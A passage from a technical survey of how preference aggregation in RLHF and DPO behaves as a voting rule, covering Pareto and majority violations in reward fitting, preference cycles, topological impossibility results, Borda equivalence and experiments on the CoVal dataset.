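| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Y′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| Z′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, because the 60% gain more from the extra warmth than they lose from the missing detail, and the 40% prefer less detail.

With only X, Y and Z, every pair splits 60 to 40, because the 60% rank them X, Y, Z and the 40% rank them Z, Y, X. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the scores are evenly spaced, with Y halfway between X and Z. Y is halfway between them in detail but not in warmth, so the best fit gives warmth no weight. Adding the near-copies changes the fit only slightly, to weights of about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for warmth. Z′ therefore scores about 0.002 less than Z, which violates Pareto optimality.

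The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the group's ranking to agree with the majority on every pair if some set of weights can achieve that, and here the weights of the 60% would do so. (Ge and colleagues make the gain in warmth smaller than the loss of detail, in which case annotators with weights (1, 1) would actually prefer Z. Rawat's larger gain fixes this slip, as would a higher weight on warmth.)

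A gap of 0.002 would hardly affect a trained policy, but the reward model also scores responses that nobody has compared. Every annotator values a response with one unit less detail than Z and two units more warmth one unit more than Z, but the reward model scores it about 0.2 lower. With β = 0.1, training would shift the odds between the two towards Z by a factor of more than seven.

More data does not prevent these violations. Rawat simulated noisy comparisons from these annotators 30 times. Bradley–Terry fitting violated both conditions in every run with 2,000 comparisons per pair, and less often with smaller samples.

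### Ways to restore agreement

One possible fix is to fit the scores to the majority's preference on each pair instead of to individual votes. Ge and colleagues show that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Every rule for linear social choice that uses only the direction of each majority can violate Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a bare majority, so when no weights can satisfy every majority, it may override the unanimous one.

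Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses information about both.

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by a majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
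3. Keep that place fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. In Rawat's simulation, it never violated Pareto optimality, and it met the majority condition in every run with 100 or more comparisons per pair. The practical benefit was small because both methods usually put X first, which is the worst response for the 40%.

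Arrow's theorem still applies to this rule. The rule has no dictator and satisfies Pareto optimality, so it must violate IIA on any three responses that annotators may rank in any order. In the running example, each response beats exactly one other, so the rule must break a three-way tie arbitrarily.

Developers would also need to know which preferences are unanimous, and large groups rarely agree completely. If each of 100 annotators independently preferred the better response with probability 0.95, all of them would agree less than 1% of the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) therefore applies the model to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each principle as a voter. Pareto optimality then means that if one response is better than another on every principle, it should get a higher reward.

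Hollender and Kraiczy also explain why fitting goes wrong. When voters disagree about a pair of responses, a large difference in scores increases the loss, whichever response scores higher. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights, and within that limit the fitted weights are the ones that reduce the loss most. Large differences between responses, and kinds of difference that appear in many comparisons, have the most influence on these weights. A small difference like the one between Z and Z′ has little influence, even when all voters agree about it.

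If developers limit the size of the weights directly, this can happen with just one annotator. Suppose the annotator has weights (0.5, 1) and compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). They slightly prefer the third response to the second. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0), because most of the possible improvement in fit comes from separating the first response from the others. These weights rank the third response below the second.

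Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models. The reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three voters are enough in both cases. The number of responses in their examples grows with the model's flexibility, from eight for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorems therefore show that a model of fixed size can always fail on some set of responses, but not that large reward models often do.

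Changing which responses people compare is more promising. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality, even for unseen responses, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. This setting is idealised, and developers who sample responses from a model would have to select or reweight comparisons to approximate it.

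### Cycles that features hide

Features also determine whether a reward model can distinguish the responses in a cycle. Suppose the features in the running example do not distinguish religious comfort (A) from secular sympathy (B), so both must get the same score. Annotators prefer A to C 40% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, which averages 57.5%. One difference in scores fits this average exactly, and the cycle disappears. But the reward model now scores A above C, even though a majority prefers C to A.

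A reward model's excess loss is how much worse it fits than the true choice probabilities would. Dong and colleagues divide this loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from choice probabilities that no set of scores can match. The table gives both for the running example, using the best scores in each case and averaging over the three pairs.

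| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B look the same | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| All three look different | 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Distinguishing A from B improves the fit by less than 1% here because the cycle cancels almost all the benefit. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that as features become finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss never rises and a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls.

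They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgements of chatbot conversations. With more features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. Cycles alone cannot explain this, because a model with finer features can reproduce any scores available with coarser ones, so its best possible total loss cannot be higher. The increase must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores. Coarser features also leave the annotators' disagreement about A and B unresolved.

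### How often majorities cycle

How much these restrictions matter depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives a lower bound for annotators who each draw a ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely. With at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

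where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle therefore falls exponentially as the number of responses grows.

With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18, form a cycle. If a longer list of responses is divided into separate sets of three, each set has an independent one-in-18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is 44% with 30 responses and 99.7% with 300. The overall chance of a cycle is higher still, since responses from different sets can also form one.

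The paper itself calls the assumption of equally likely rankings strong and often unrealistic. The assumption implies that no response is better than any other, so annotators would be as likely to rank a garbled string first as a helpful answer. It also rules out shared values that would lead many annotators to similar rankings.

The paper therefore proves a similar result for the Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. Each annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses, and so on. The chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast if all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers.

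This is more realistic, but all annotators still draw from the same weights, so their differences are random variation around a common standard. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the majorities in a large enough group of annotators would almost certainly follow the weights, so they would contain no cycles. The theorem holds the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. Many responses then have almost equal weights, and the majorities in a small group can easily form a cycle among some of them by chance. The result is weak evidence that large populations have cyclic preferences.

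Cycles are less common when there are few responses. In a simulation in the same paper, about 6% of all possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, so it doesn't estimate how often cycles occur among real people either. The paper cites a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences in real data.

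Cycles also appear when the voters are performance measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, using six measures, including accuracy, speed and length of output. For each subject, the researchers looked for three measures and three models that formed a majority cycle, and they found at least one such cycle in 51 subjects. This does not mean that most sets of three models form cycles, because there were 20 ways to choose three measures and many ways to choose three models. The measures also conflict by design, whereas people often agree that one answer is better, so the result is more relevant to developers who combine several criteria than to those who combine annotators.

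Measuring how often cycles occur among people takes many judgements of the same responses. Suppose a large population has the same three rankings as the running example, in the same proportions. If ten randomly chosen annotators compared all three responses, their majorities would reproduce the cycle only about 32% of the time, compared with about 97% for 100 annotators. Small groups can also produce cycles that do not exist in the population, so counting cycles in a dataset with a few labels per pair could give a rate that is too high or too low.

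## When small changes in opinion must have small effects

Annotators do not always give the same answer twice, and developers usually hear from only a sample of the people they want to serve, so the preference profile they work with is always slightly wrong. This is a good reason to use a continuous aggregation rule, whose result never jumps when preferences change slightly. Continuity of the rule is a separate assumption from continuity of each annotator's own preferences over lotteries. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, required a continuous rule in place of IIA and reached another impossibility result.

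### A circle of preferences

Chichilnisky's theorem concerns rules that combine annotators' preferences into a group preference of the same kind. The rule must be continuous and anonymous, and it must respect unanimity, meaning that if all annotators have the same preference, the group has it too. This unanimity condition is weaker than Pareto optimality, which also applies when people agree about one pair and disagree about the rest. If the possible preferences form a sphere, the simplest case being a circle, no rule for two or more annotators meets all three conditions. According to *Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox* (Chèze, 2018), Eckmann proved the same result independently in 1954.

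*Topological Social Choice* (Lauwers, 1999) explains that continuity does not restrict rules for ranking a few fixed responses, because two different rankings are never arbitrarily close. But expected-utility preferences over lotteries can vary gradually. Suppose we again scale each annotator's utilities from 0 to 1 and start with utilities of (1, 0, 0) for A, B and C.

1. Raise B to reach (1, 1, 0), then lower A to reach (0, 1, 0).
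2. Raise C to reach (0, 1, 1), then lower B to reach (0, 0, 1).
3. Raise A to reach (1, 0, 1), then lower C to return to (1, 0, 0).

This path passes through every expected-utility preference over three responses exactly once, except total indifference, and ends where it began, so these preferences form a circle. Chichilnisky (1983) proved in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* that the impossibility holds for any finite number of responses greater than two.

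Adding up utilities fails when two annotators have opposite preferences. Suppose one has utilities close to (1, 0.5, 0) and the other has exactly (0, 0.5, 1).

| First annotator | Total | Group preference after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.51, 0) | (1, 1.01, 1) | (0, 1, 0), with B best |
| (1, 0.50, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | Total indifference, which is excluded |
| (1, 0.49, 0) | (1, 0.99, 1) | (1, 0, 1), with B worst |

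A change of 0.02 in one annotator's utility for B moves B from first place to last.

Lauwers gives a short proof that every other rule also fails. Suppose a continuous rule combines the preferences of 100 annotators. If 99 of them stay fixed while the last annotator's preference goes once round the circle, the group's preference must change gradually and end where it started. It therefore goes round a whole number of times, d, which may be zero or negative. The other annotators' preferences cannot affect d, because changing them gradually could only change d gradually, and a whole number cannot change that way. By anonymity, d is the same for every annotator. If all 100 annotators go round together, the group goes round 100d times, just as it would if they went one after another. Unanimity requires it to go round once, but no whole number d satisfies 100d = 1.

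Giving up anonymity does not help much. Lauwers shows that if a continuous rule satisfies the Pareto condition, d is 1 for a single annotator and 0 for everyone else. That annotator can obtain any group preference by choosing what to report, whatever the others report, but need not be a dictator. For example, a rule for two annotators can give the first more weight the more they disagree.

Chèze drops anonymity and unanimity, and requires only that the group's preference move closer to yours when another annotator adopts your preference. With three or more annotators, no continuous rule on a sphere satisfies this either.

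### Preferences that leave no hole

In 1983, Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed that, for a broad class of connected spaces, a rule that meets the three conditions exists for every number of annotators if and only if the space of preferences is contractible. A space is contractible if one can shrink it gradually to a single point without leaving it. A disc is contractible, but a circle is not, because one would have to cut it first. Weinberger showed in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (2001) that a space of finite complexity must be contractible if such a rule exists for even one group size above one.

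Contractibility does not guarantee a sensible rule. Suppose nobody may have utilities of exactly (1, 0, 0). The circle without this point is an arc, which is contractible, and averaging annotators' positions along the arc meets all three conditions. But two annotators with utilities of (1, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01) almost agree, and both like A far more than anything else. They are near opposite ends of the arc, so their average is in the middle, at (0, 1, 1), where A is worst.

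A sensible rule does exist under a more natural kind of agreement, in which all annotators prefer A, B and C to a garbled string D. Relative utilitarianism, which adds up the scaled utilities, then meets all three conditions, though it still violates IIA. D always scores zero and some other response always scores well above it, so the totals are never all close to equal, and scaling them causes no jump. So a response that everyone considers worst is enough to avoid Chichilnisky's theorem, and language models can easily produce one.

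Fang's *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (September 2026) applies the idea to rankings with ties. It replaces continuity with face-monotonicity. Under this condition, if annotators turn some strict preferences into ties, the group may also turn strict preferences into ties, but it may not form new strict preferences or reverse existing ones.

The Borda count violates this condition. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and developers break ties alphabetically. All three responses score 3, so the group ranking is A > B > C. If the first annotator becomes indifferent between A and B, the scores of A, B and C become 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the group ranking becomes B > C > A.

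Fang proves that an anonymous, face-monotonic rule that respects unanimity can exist only if every connected part of the space of preferences is contractible. Without total indifference, the rankings of three responses form a circle, which is not contractible. Its six arcs represent the strict rankings, and the six points joining them represent the rankings with one tie. If the responses are a direct answer S, an answer with a warning M, and a refusal R, single-peakedness with M in the middle removes the two strict rankings that put M last and the ranking that ties S and R above M. The remaining rankings form an arc, which is contractible.

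Single-peaked preferences over any larger number of responses are also contractible. For three responses, Fang also constructs a suitable rule, which arranges the nine remaining preferences along the arc and takes the median annotator's position. If the number of annotators is even, the rule adds one vote for the midpoint, where M is best and the other two tie. Nobody has yet shown whether a suitable rule always exists for more than three responses.

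### Whether indifference is close to other preferences

Chichilnisky's 1983 theorem allows total indifference but treats it as an isolated point that no other preferences approach. A group preference that changes gradually therefore can't move between indifference and any other preference. So if none of the annotators is indifferent, the group must be indifferent in every profile or in none. Unanimity rules out indifference in every profile, so the group can never be indifferent, even when two annotators' preferences cancel out and indifference seems the natural result.

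Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, argues that combining preferences therefore does not cause the impossibility. In the example with opposed annotators, the total changes only from (1, 1.01, 1) to (1, 0.99, 1). The jump happens afterwards, when we scale the total and lose track of how small its differences were.

The theorem depends on the topology, which defines when preferences are close. Lauwers describes an alternative topology by Le Breton and Uriarte that makes averaging continuous by treating total indifference as close to every preference. Greenfield and Zhang (2018), in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, similarly add total indifference to a space of group preferences and make the space contractible. This avoids the theorem but leaves the rule's behaviour unchanged, so B still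 falls from first place to last when one utility drops by 0.02.

Chichilnisky (1991), in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*, answered critics by adopting a different topology and proving that several spaces of preferences are contractible. One of these spaces consists of strictly quasiconcave preferences, under which a mix of two equally good options is better than either. This space excludes expected-utility preferences, under which the mix is exactly as good as either option.

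Keeping the numbers, as Huang suggests, makes a practical difference. Suppose the reward for each response is the two annotators' average utility, which is (0.5, 0.505, 0.5) before the change and (0.5, 0.495, 0.5) after it. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the trained policy returns B about 34% of the time before the change and 32% after it. But averaging again requires the annotators' utilities to be on a common scale.

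### Averaging ideal lotteries

Developers could instead ask each annotator for one ideal lottery and average the answers, which is called linear pooling. Lotteries over three responses form a triangle, which is convex, so the average is always another lottery. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints*, note that averaging people's favourite points in a convex set is continuous and anonymous and respects unanimity. With 100 annotators, one annotator can change any response's probability by at most 0.01.

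Pooling is simple because it discards most of the annotators' preferences. Under both expected utility and pairwise comparison, an annotator's ideal lottery returns their favourite response for certain. Pooling in the running example therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and second choices have no effect. Suppose the 40 annotators who rank A first moved C to second place. C would then beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. The maximal lottery would return C for certain, but pooling would still return it with probability 0.25.

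Annotators who want a mix have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that, of two responses A and B, 60 annotators want A 70% of the time and 40 want it 20% of the time. Their honest answers average 50%. Each of the 60 can bring the result closer to their ideal by asking for 100%, and each of the 40 can do the same by asking for 0%. If everyone exaggerates this way, A gets 60%.

Taking the median answer would remove this incentive, because someone who wants more than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more. However, the median does not extend easily to three responses. In the running example, each response has a majority who want its probability to be zero, so all three medians are zero, although the probabilities must sum to one.

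### Majority rule near an even split

Pairwise-comparison preferences avoid Chichilnisky's theorem in another way. Each ranking determines one set of preferences over lotteries, so with finitely many responses there are only finitely many preferences, and none is arbitrarily close to another. But the share of annotators who hold each ranking can change slightly, and a slight change can have a large effect on the maximal lottery.

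With two responses, A and B, a 51–49 split gives A a probability of 1, and a 49–51 split gives it 0. If 51% of a large population prefer A, about 38% of random samples of 100 annotators would favor B, and the model would then always return B. Any rule that follows the majority must jump in this way. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig could still assume continuity when they derived maximal lotteries, because their version lets the rule return every lottery at an exact tie, whereas a developer has to pick one of those lotteries.

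Such jumps can also occur when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 49 annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 16 rank them C, A, B. The maximal lottery gives A probability 0.68, B 0.02 and C 0.30. If two of the 16 switch to the ranking A, B, C, then A beats both other responses and its probability rises to 1.

A KL penalty makes the lottery change more smoothly as opinions change. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives a formula for the target lottery of NLHF when the penalty has weight τ. Each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(M/(2τ)), where M is the response's expected normalised margin against a response drawn from the same lottery.

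With two responses, let m be the normalised margin of A over B. The expected margin is p(B)m for A and −p(A)m for B. These differ by m, since the two probabilities add up to 1. With a uniform reference policy, the formula therefore becomes the logistic function

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/(2τ))).

A 51–49 split has a normalised margin of 0.02. At τ = 0.01, A's probability is 0.73 with this split and 0.27 with a 49–51 split. The table compares this rule with the others when each annotator wants their favourite response to be chosen with certainty.

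| Split for A | Maximal lottery | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 55–45 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 65–35 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 100–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |

A larger penalty makes the result smoother but gives the majority less influence. τ would have to be about 0.25 to limit one annotator in 100 to a change of about 0.01, as pooling does. Even a unanimous group would then get its preferred response only 88% of the time.

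With a small penalty, moving a response up in an annotator's ranking can also lower its probability. Holliday and colleagues tested rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with four responses per prompt and about 17 annotators on average. For one prompt, at τ = 0.01, such a change lowered the response's probability from 0.59 to 0.45. They prove that when every annotator ranks all the responses, this can happen if and only if τ is below 1/8. The paper that introduced NLHF reports experiments with values between 0.005 and 0.02. At τ = 1/8, a response that 60% of annotators prefer to its only rival gets a probability of only 0.69.

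Real reference policies are also far from uniform. One base model gave two of the four responses to the same prompt reference probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.00000000016. If these were the only two options and τ were 0.01, the less likely response would need support from about 72.5% of annotators to reach even odds. With 70% support, it would appear only about 8% of the time. The penalty would move the steep part of the curve away from an even split, so the response that a clear majority prefers could appear less often than the other.

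With a uniform reference policy, a small penalty only slightly reduces the average number of annotators who get the response they prefer. At 51–49, that number is 51 under the maximal lottery, about 50.5 under the penalised rule with τ = 0.01, and 50.0 under pooling. At 90–10, it is about 90 under both the maximal lottery and the penalised rule, and 82 under pooling.

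## The voting rule inside reward models and DPO

Developers who use RLHF or DPO choose a loss function, which measures how badly a set of scores fits the annotators' labels. In doing so they also choose a voting rule, usually without intending to, because minimising the loss combines the labels in a particular way. When annotators disagree, the resulting scores rank the responses much as the Borda count would.

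### Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons

The Bradley–Terry probability that response a beats response b can also be written as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Let c(a, b) be the number of annotators who preferred a to b. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most likely, which means maximising

Σ c(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs.

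Only the counts matter here, so it makes no difference who gave which label. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives one equation for each response:

Σ c(a, b) = Σ n(a, b) σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all other responses b,

where n(a, b) is the number of annotators who compared a with b. The left side is the number of comparisons that a won, and the right side is the number that the fitted model predicts.

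Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. If a has a higher fitted score than b, the model predicts more wins for a than for b, both against each of the other responses and in their direct comparison. So a has a higher predicted total than b, and by the equation it also has a higher actual total. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by total wins. When annotators rank all the responses, these totals are the Borda scores.

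Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for reward models, assuming unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a separate score for each response. Holliday and colleagues trace the result for complete rankings to a 2009 article by Lowell Bruce Anderson and others. The 2023 theorem covers anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, or the instructions when developers mix labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

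In the running example, the fit gives these scores.

| Response | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 0.07 |
| B | 110 | 0.13 |
| C | 85 | −0.20 |

The model predicts that 48% of annotators prefer A to B, 58% prefer B to C and 43% prefer C to A. The actual figures are 65%, 75% and 60%. All three predictions are wrong, but each output's total across its two comparisons is right. For example, A's predicted shares are 48% against B and 57% against C, and its actual shares are 65% and 40%, so both pairs add up to 105. The scores make the group look nearly indifferent, although every annotator has a firm ranking.

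Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement remains visible. On a dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this method detected where the two conflicted. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

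### From scores to a lottery

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. We can turn this around and write the score as

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy directly, so in theory it reaches the same lottery as RLHF with the same labels and β. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) restates the Borda result for DPO, where the ratio π/π_ref ranks the responses by Borda score.

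With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO returns A with probability 0.33, B with 0.65 and C with 0.02. The maximal lottery for the same annotators gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so DPO most often returns B, the response the lottery returns least often.

The theorem concerns only the order, but Stanford's textbook chapter states that DPO raises probabilities in proportion to Borda scores. If that were right, A, B and C, with scores of 105, 110 and 85, would have probabilities of about 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28.

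DPO's output is random only because of the KL penalty. A lottery's average reward is highest when it always returns B, and at β = 0.01 the policy returns B 99.9% of the time. Arrow's theorem still applies to the scores behind the lottery. When each response has its own score, the condition they violate is IIA.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show such a violation with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with a Borda score of 7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. Without green, blue beats red three to two. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, adding green would cut blue's probability from 98% to about 5%.

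One can defend red as the compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. This defence depends on assuming that two people who put green between red and blue must dislike blue strongly, which their rankings don't show.

### Which responses annotators compare

Developers usually sample the responses that annotators compare from a model, so some responses come up more often than others. If they draw both responses in each pair independently from a distribution μ, the fitted order follows a weighted Borda score, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes as

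½μ(a) + Σ μ(b) P(a beats b), summed over all other responses b.

This is the chance that a beats a randomly sampled opponent, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. In the running example, any of the three responses can come first.

| Share of samples (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.440 |
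| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.535 |

A overtakes B when C makes up less than 30% of the samples, because most of B's wins are against C. If the shares of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, all three responses score exactly 0.5. These shares are the probabilities in the maximal lottery, which ties with every response.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence. Shirali and colleagues give an example with unlimited data in which raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Those two were almost tied, with scores about 0.001 apart, so the trained policy would barely change.

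Their example from survey data is somewhat more realistic. They used a question in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, then treated the answers as responses to compare. With uniform sampling, the third answer ranked first, although each group ranked it second or third. When they shifted a fifth of the sampling probability, a different answer ranked first. They chose both the question and the shift, so the example shows that this can happen with real opinions, but not how often.

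Stanford's chapter points out that it also matters who labels which pairs. If mostly religious annotators compared A with B and mostly secular ones compared B with C, the pooled counts would not represent the preferences of any actual group.

### Near-duplicate responses

Rewordings change the sample in the same way. Suppose developers again add a rewording B′ that every annotator ranks next to B, this time with half preferring each version. With all pairs compared equally often, A wins 170 comparisons, B and B′ win 160 each, and C wins 110. A now leads because it beats both versions of secular sympathy.

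With a uniform reference policy over the four responses and β = 0.1, A's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The two versions of secular sympathy have a combined probability of 0.42, down from 0.65 for B alone, even though they now have half of the reference probability. Adding B′ would not change A's probability in the maximal lottery.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formally requires that adding a response change the fitted rewards as little as we like, if the response is close enough to an existing one. This is stricter than the traditional condition on voting rules, which concerns only the winner. Standard reward fitting fails the requirement, but the paper reports that a weighted version of the loss meets it, provided that preferences change gradually as the text changes. In the example, giving B and B′ each half the weight of the other responses would restore the original order.

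*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adds the caveat that rewards should sometimes change when the original dataset was not representative. A developer would have to judge whether ten answers are similar because the model tends to repeat itself or because many good answers really are alike.

### One label per comparison

The Borda result assumes many labels for each pair. Xiao and colleagues instead consider the case where exactly one annotator labels each pair. Each comparison is then a win or a loss rather than a vote share, and a response's total is the number of responses it beats, which is its Copeland score. A response that wins all its comparisons ranks first because it has the highest possible total. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF respects majorities under these conditions and offer this as an explanation of why it works well in practice.

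However, the "majority" in this theorem is the one annotator who labelled the pair. In the colour example, suppose a randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red wins both of its own with probability 40%, since everyone prefers it to green. In the other 24% of cases the labels form a cycle. Red is therefore slightly more likely than blue to win both comparisons, although most people rank blue first. Borda also ranks red above blue. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would probably also average their labels, which would move its ranking back towards the Borda order.

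Single labels can also leave the fit with no finite solution. If one response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit. Developers therefore have to limit the scores, for example by penalising large ones or stopping training early.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it comes from the cost of paying a second annotator. For datasets with several labels per pair, they suggest fitting to the majority's preference on each pair. This method can violate Pareto optimality when scores depend on features, but if each response has its own score, it always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimous preferences. It would pick blue in the colour example. In the running example, all three responses would tie, so the policy would not move from the reference.

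### How much the reference policy decides

The reference policy often supplies the responses that annotators compare, and it also directly affects DPO's result. In the running example, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of B over A by about 1.96. If the reference policy is more than 1.96 times as likely to return A as B, the trained policy still returns A more often.

Real reference policies are often far more lopsided than this, because the probability ratios of individual tokens multiply. If each of 300 tokens is 10% more probable in one response than in another, the first response is about 2.6 trillion times more probable.

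Holliday and colleagues measured the effect on CoVal, the OpenAI dataset of rankings (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, a model described several views of the ideal answer, then wrote responses to fit them. Participants ranked four of these responses, picked at random. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. The prompts and responses were meant to bring out differences in values, so disagreement is probably more common in CoVal than in ordinary annotation.

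Holliday and colleagues used reference probabilities from three base models to calculate DPO's target lottery at β = 0.1, a common default, for 1,320 of the 1,399 CoVal profiles. The others have no finite solution. For 85% to 88% of the 1,320, depending on the model, the target moved less than 1% of the probability between responses. In those cases the annotators' rankings made almost no difference to how often the model would return each of the four responses.

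### Adding annotators and training in stages

Holliday and colleagues treat DPO as a voting rule that takes a profile and a reference policy and returns a lottery. They prove that this rule is monotone for every β, so moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Unlike NLHF, DPO also returns the same lottery if developers train on one group's labels and then on another's, using the first result as the new reference policy, or do so in the reverse order. This is because each stage only multiplies the probabilities by fixed factors.

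Training in stages still differs from pooling the labels. In the running example, training twice on the same labels would raise B's probability from 0.65 to 0.79, while pooling two copies of those labels would leave it at 0.65.

DPO also fails positive involvement, the condition that adding an annotator who ranks a response first never lowers that response's probability. The Borda count satisfies it. An example from the paper's proof starts with three annotators, whose rankings are X > Z > Y, Z > X > Y and Z > Y > X. A fourth annotator then adds the ranking X > Y > Z. In the table, a response's strength is exp(r), where r is its fitted score.

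| | Wins of X | Wins of Y | Wins of Z | Strength of X relative to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.14 |
| Four annotators | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 |

Although X gains two wins and Y only one, Y's score moves slightly closer to X's. This is because Y had won just one of its six comparisons, and an extra win raises a very low score more than a score in the middle of the scale. At β = 0.1, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power, so the odds of X over Y fall by about 37%.

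With a uniform reference policy, X still benefits, because it gains far more against Z than it loses against Y. But if the reference policy almost never returns Z and is 75,000 times as likely to return Y as X, the fourth annotator lowers X's probability from about 56% to 44%.

Such lopsided reference policies are normal in CoVal. For one prompt, adding an annotator who ranked a response first lowered that response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. For another, adding an annotator who ranked a response last raised that response's probability from 0.07 to 0.999. The table shows how many profiles, at β = 0.1, contained a violation of either kind that changed a probability by at least 0.01.

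| Base model | Profiles with a violation | Share of profiles sensitive to one annotator | Share of all 1,320 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 22 | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16 | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 21 | 19.6% | 1.6% |

A profile is sensitive if removing one annotator changes the probability of that person's first or last choice by at least 0.01. Holliday and colleagues prefer to measure violations as a share of sensitive profiles, because a low rate across all profiles is not reassuring if one annotator rarely affects the result. The share of all profiles is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how many prompts have the problem. Most violations were much smaller than the two extreme cases, with a median change of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. With a uniform reference policy, violations were negligible.

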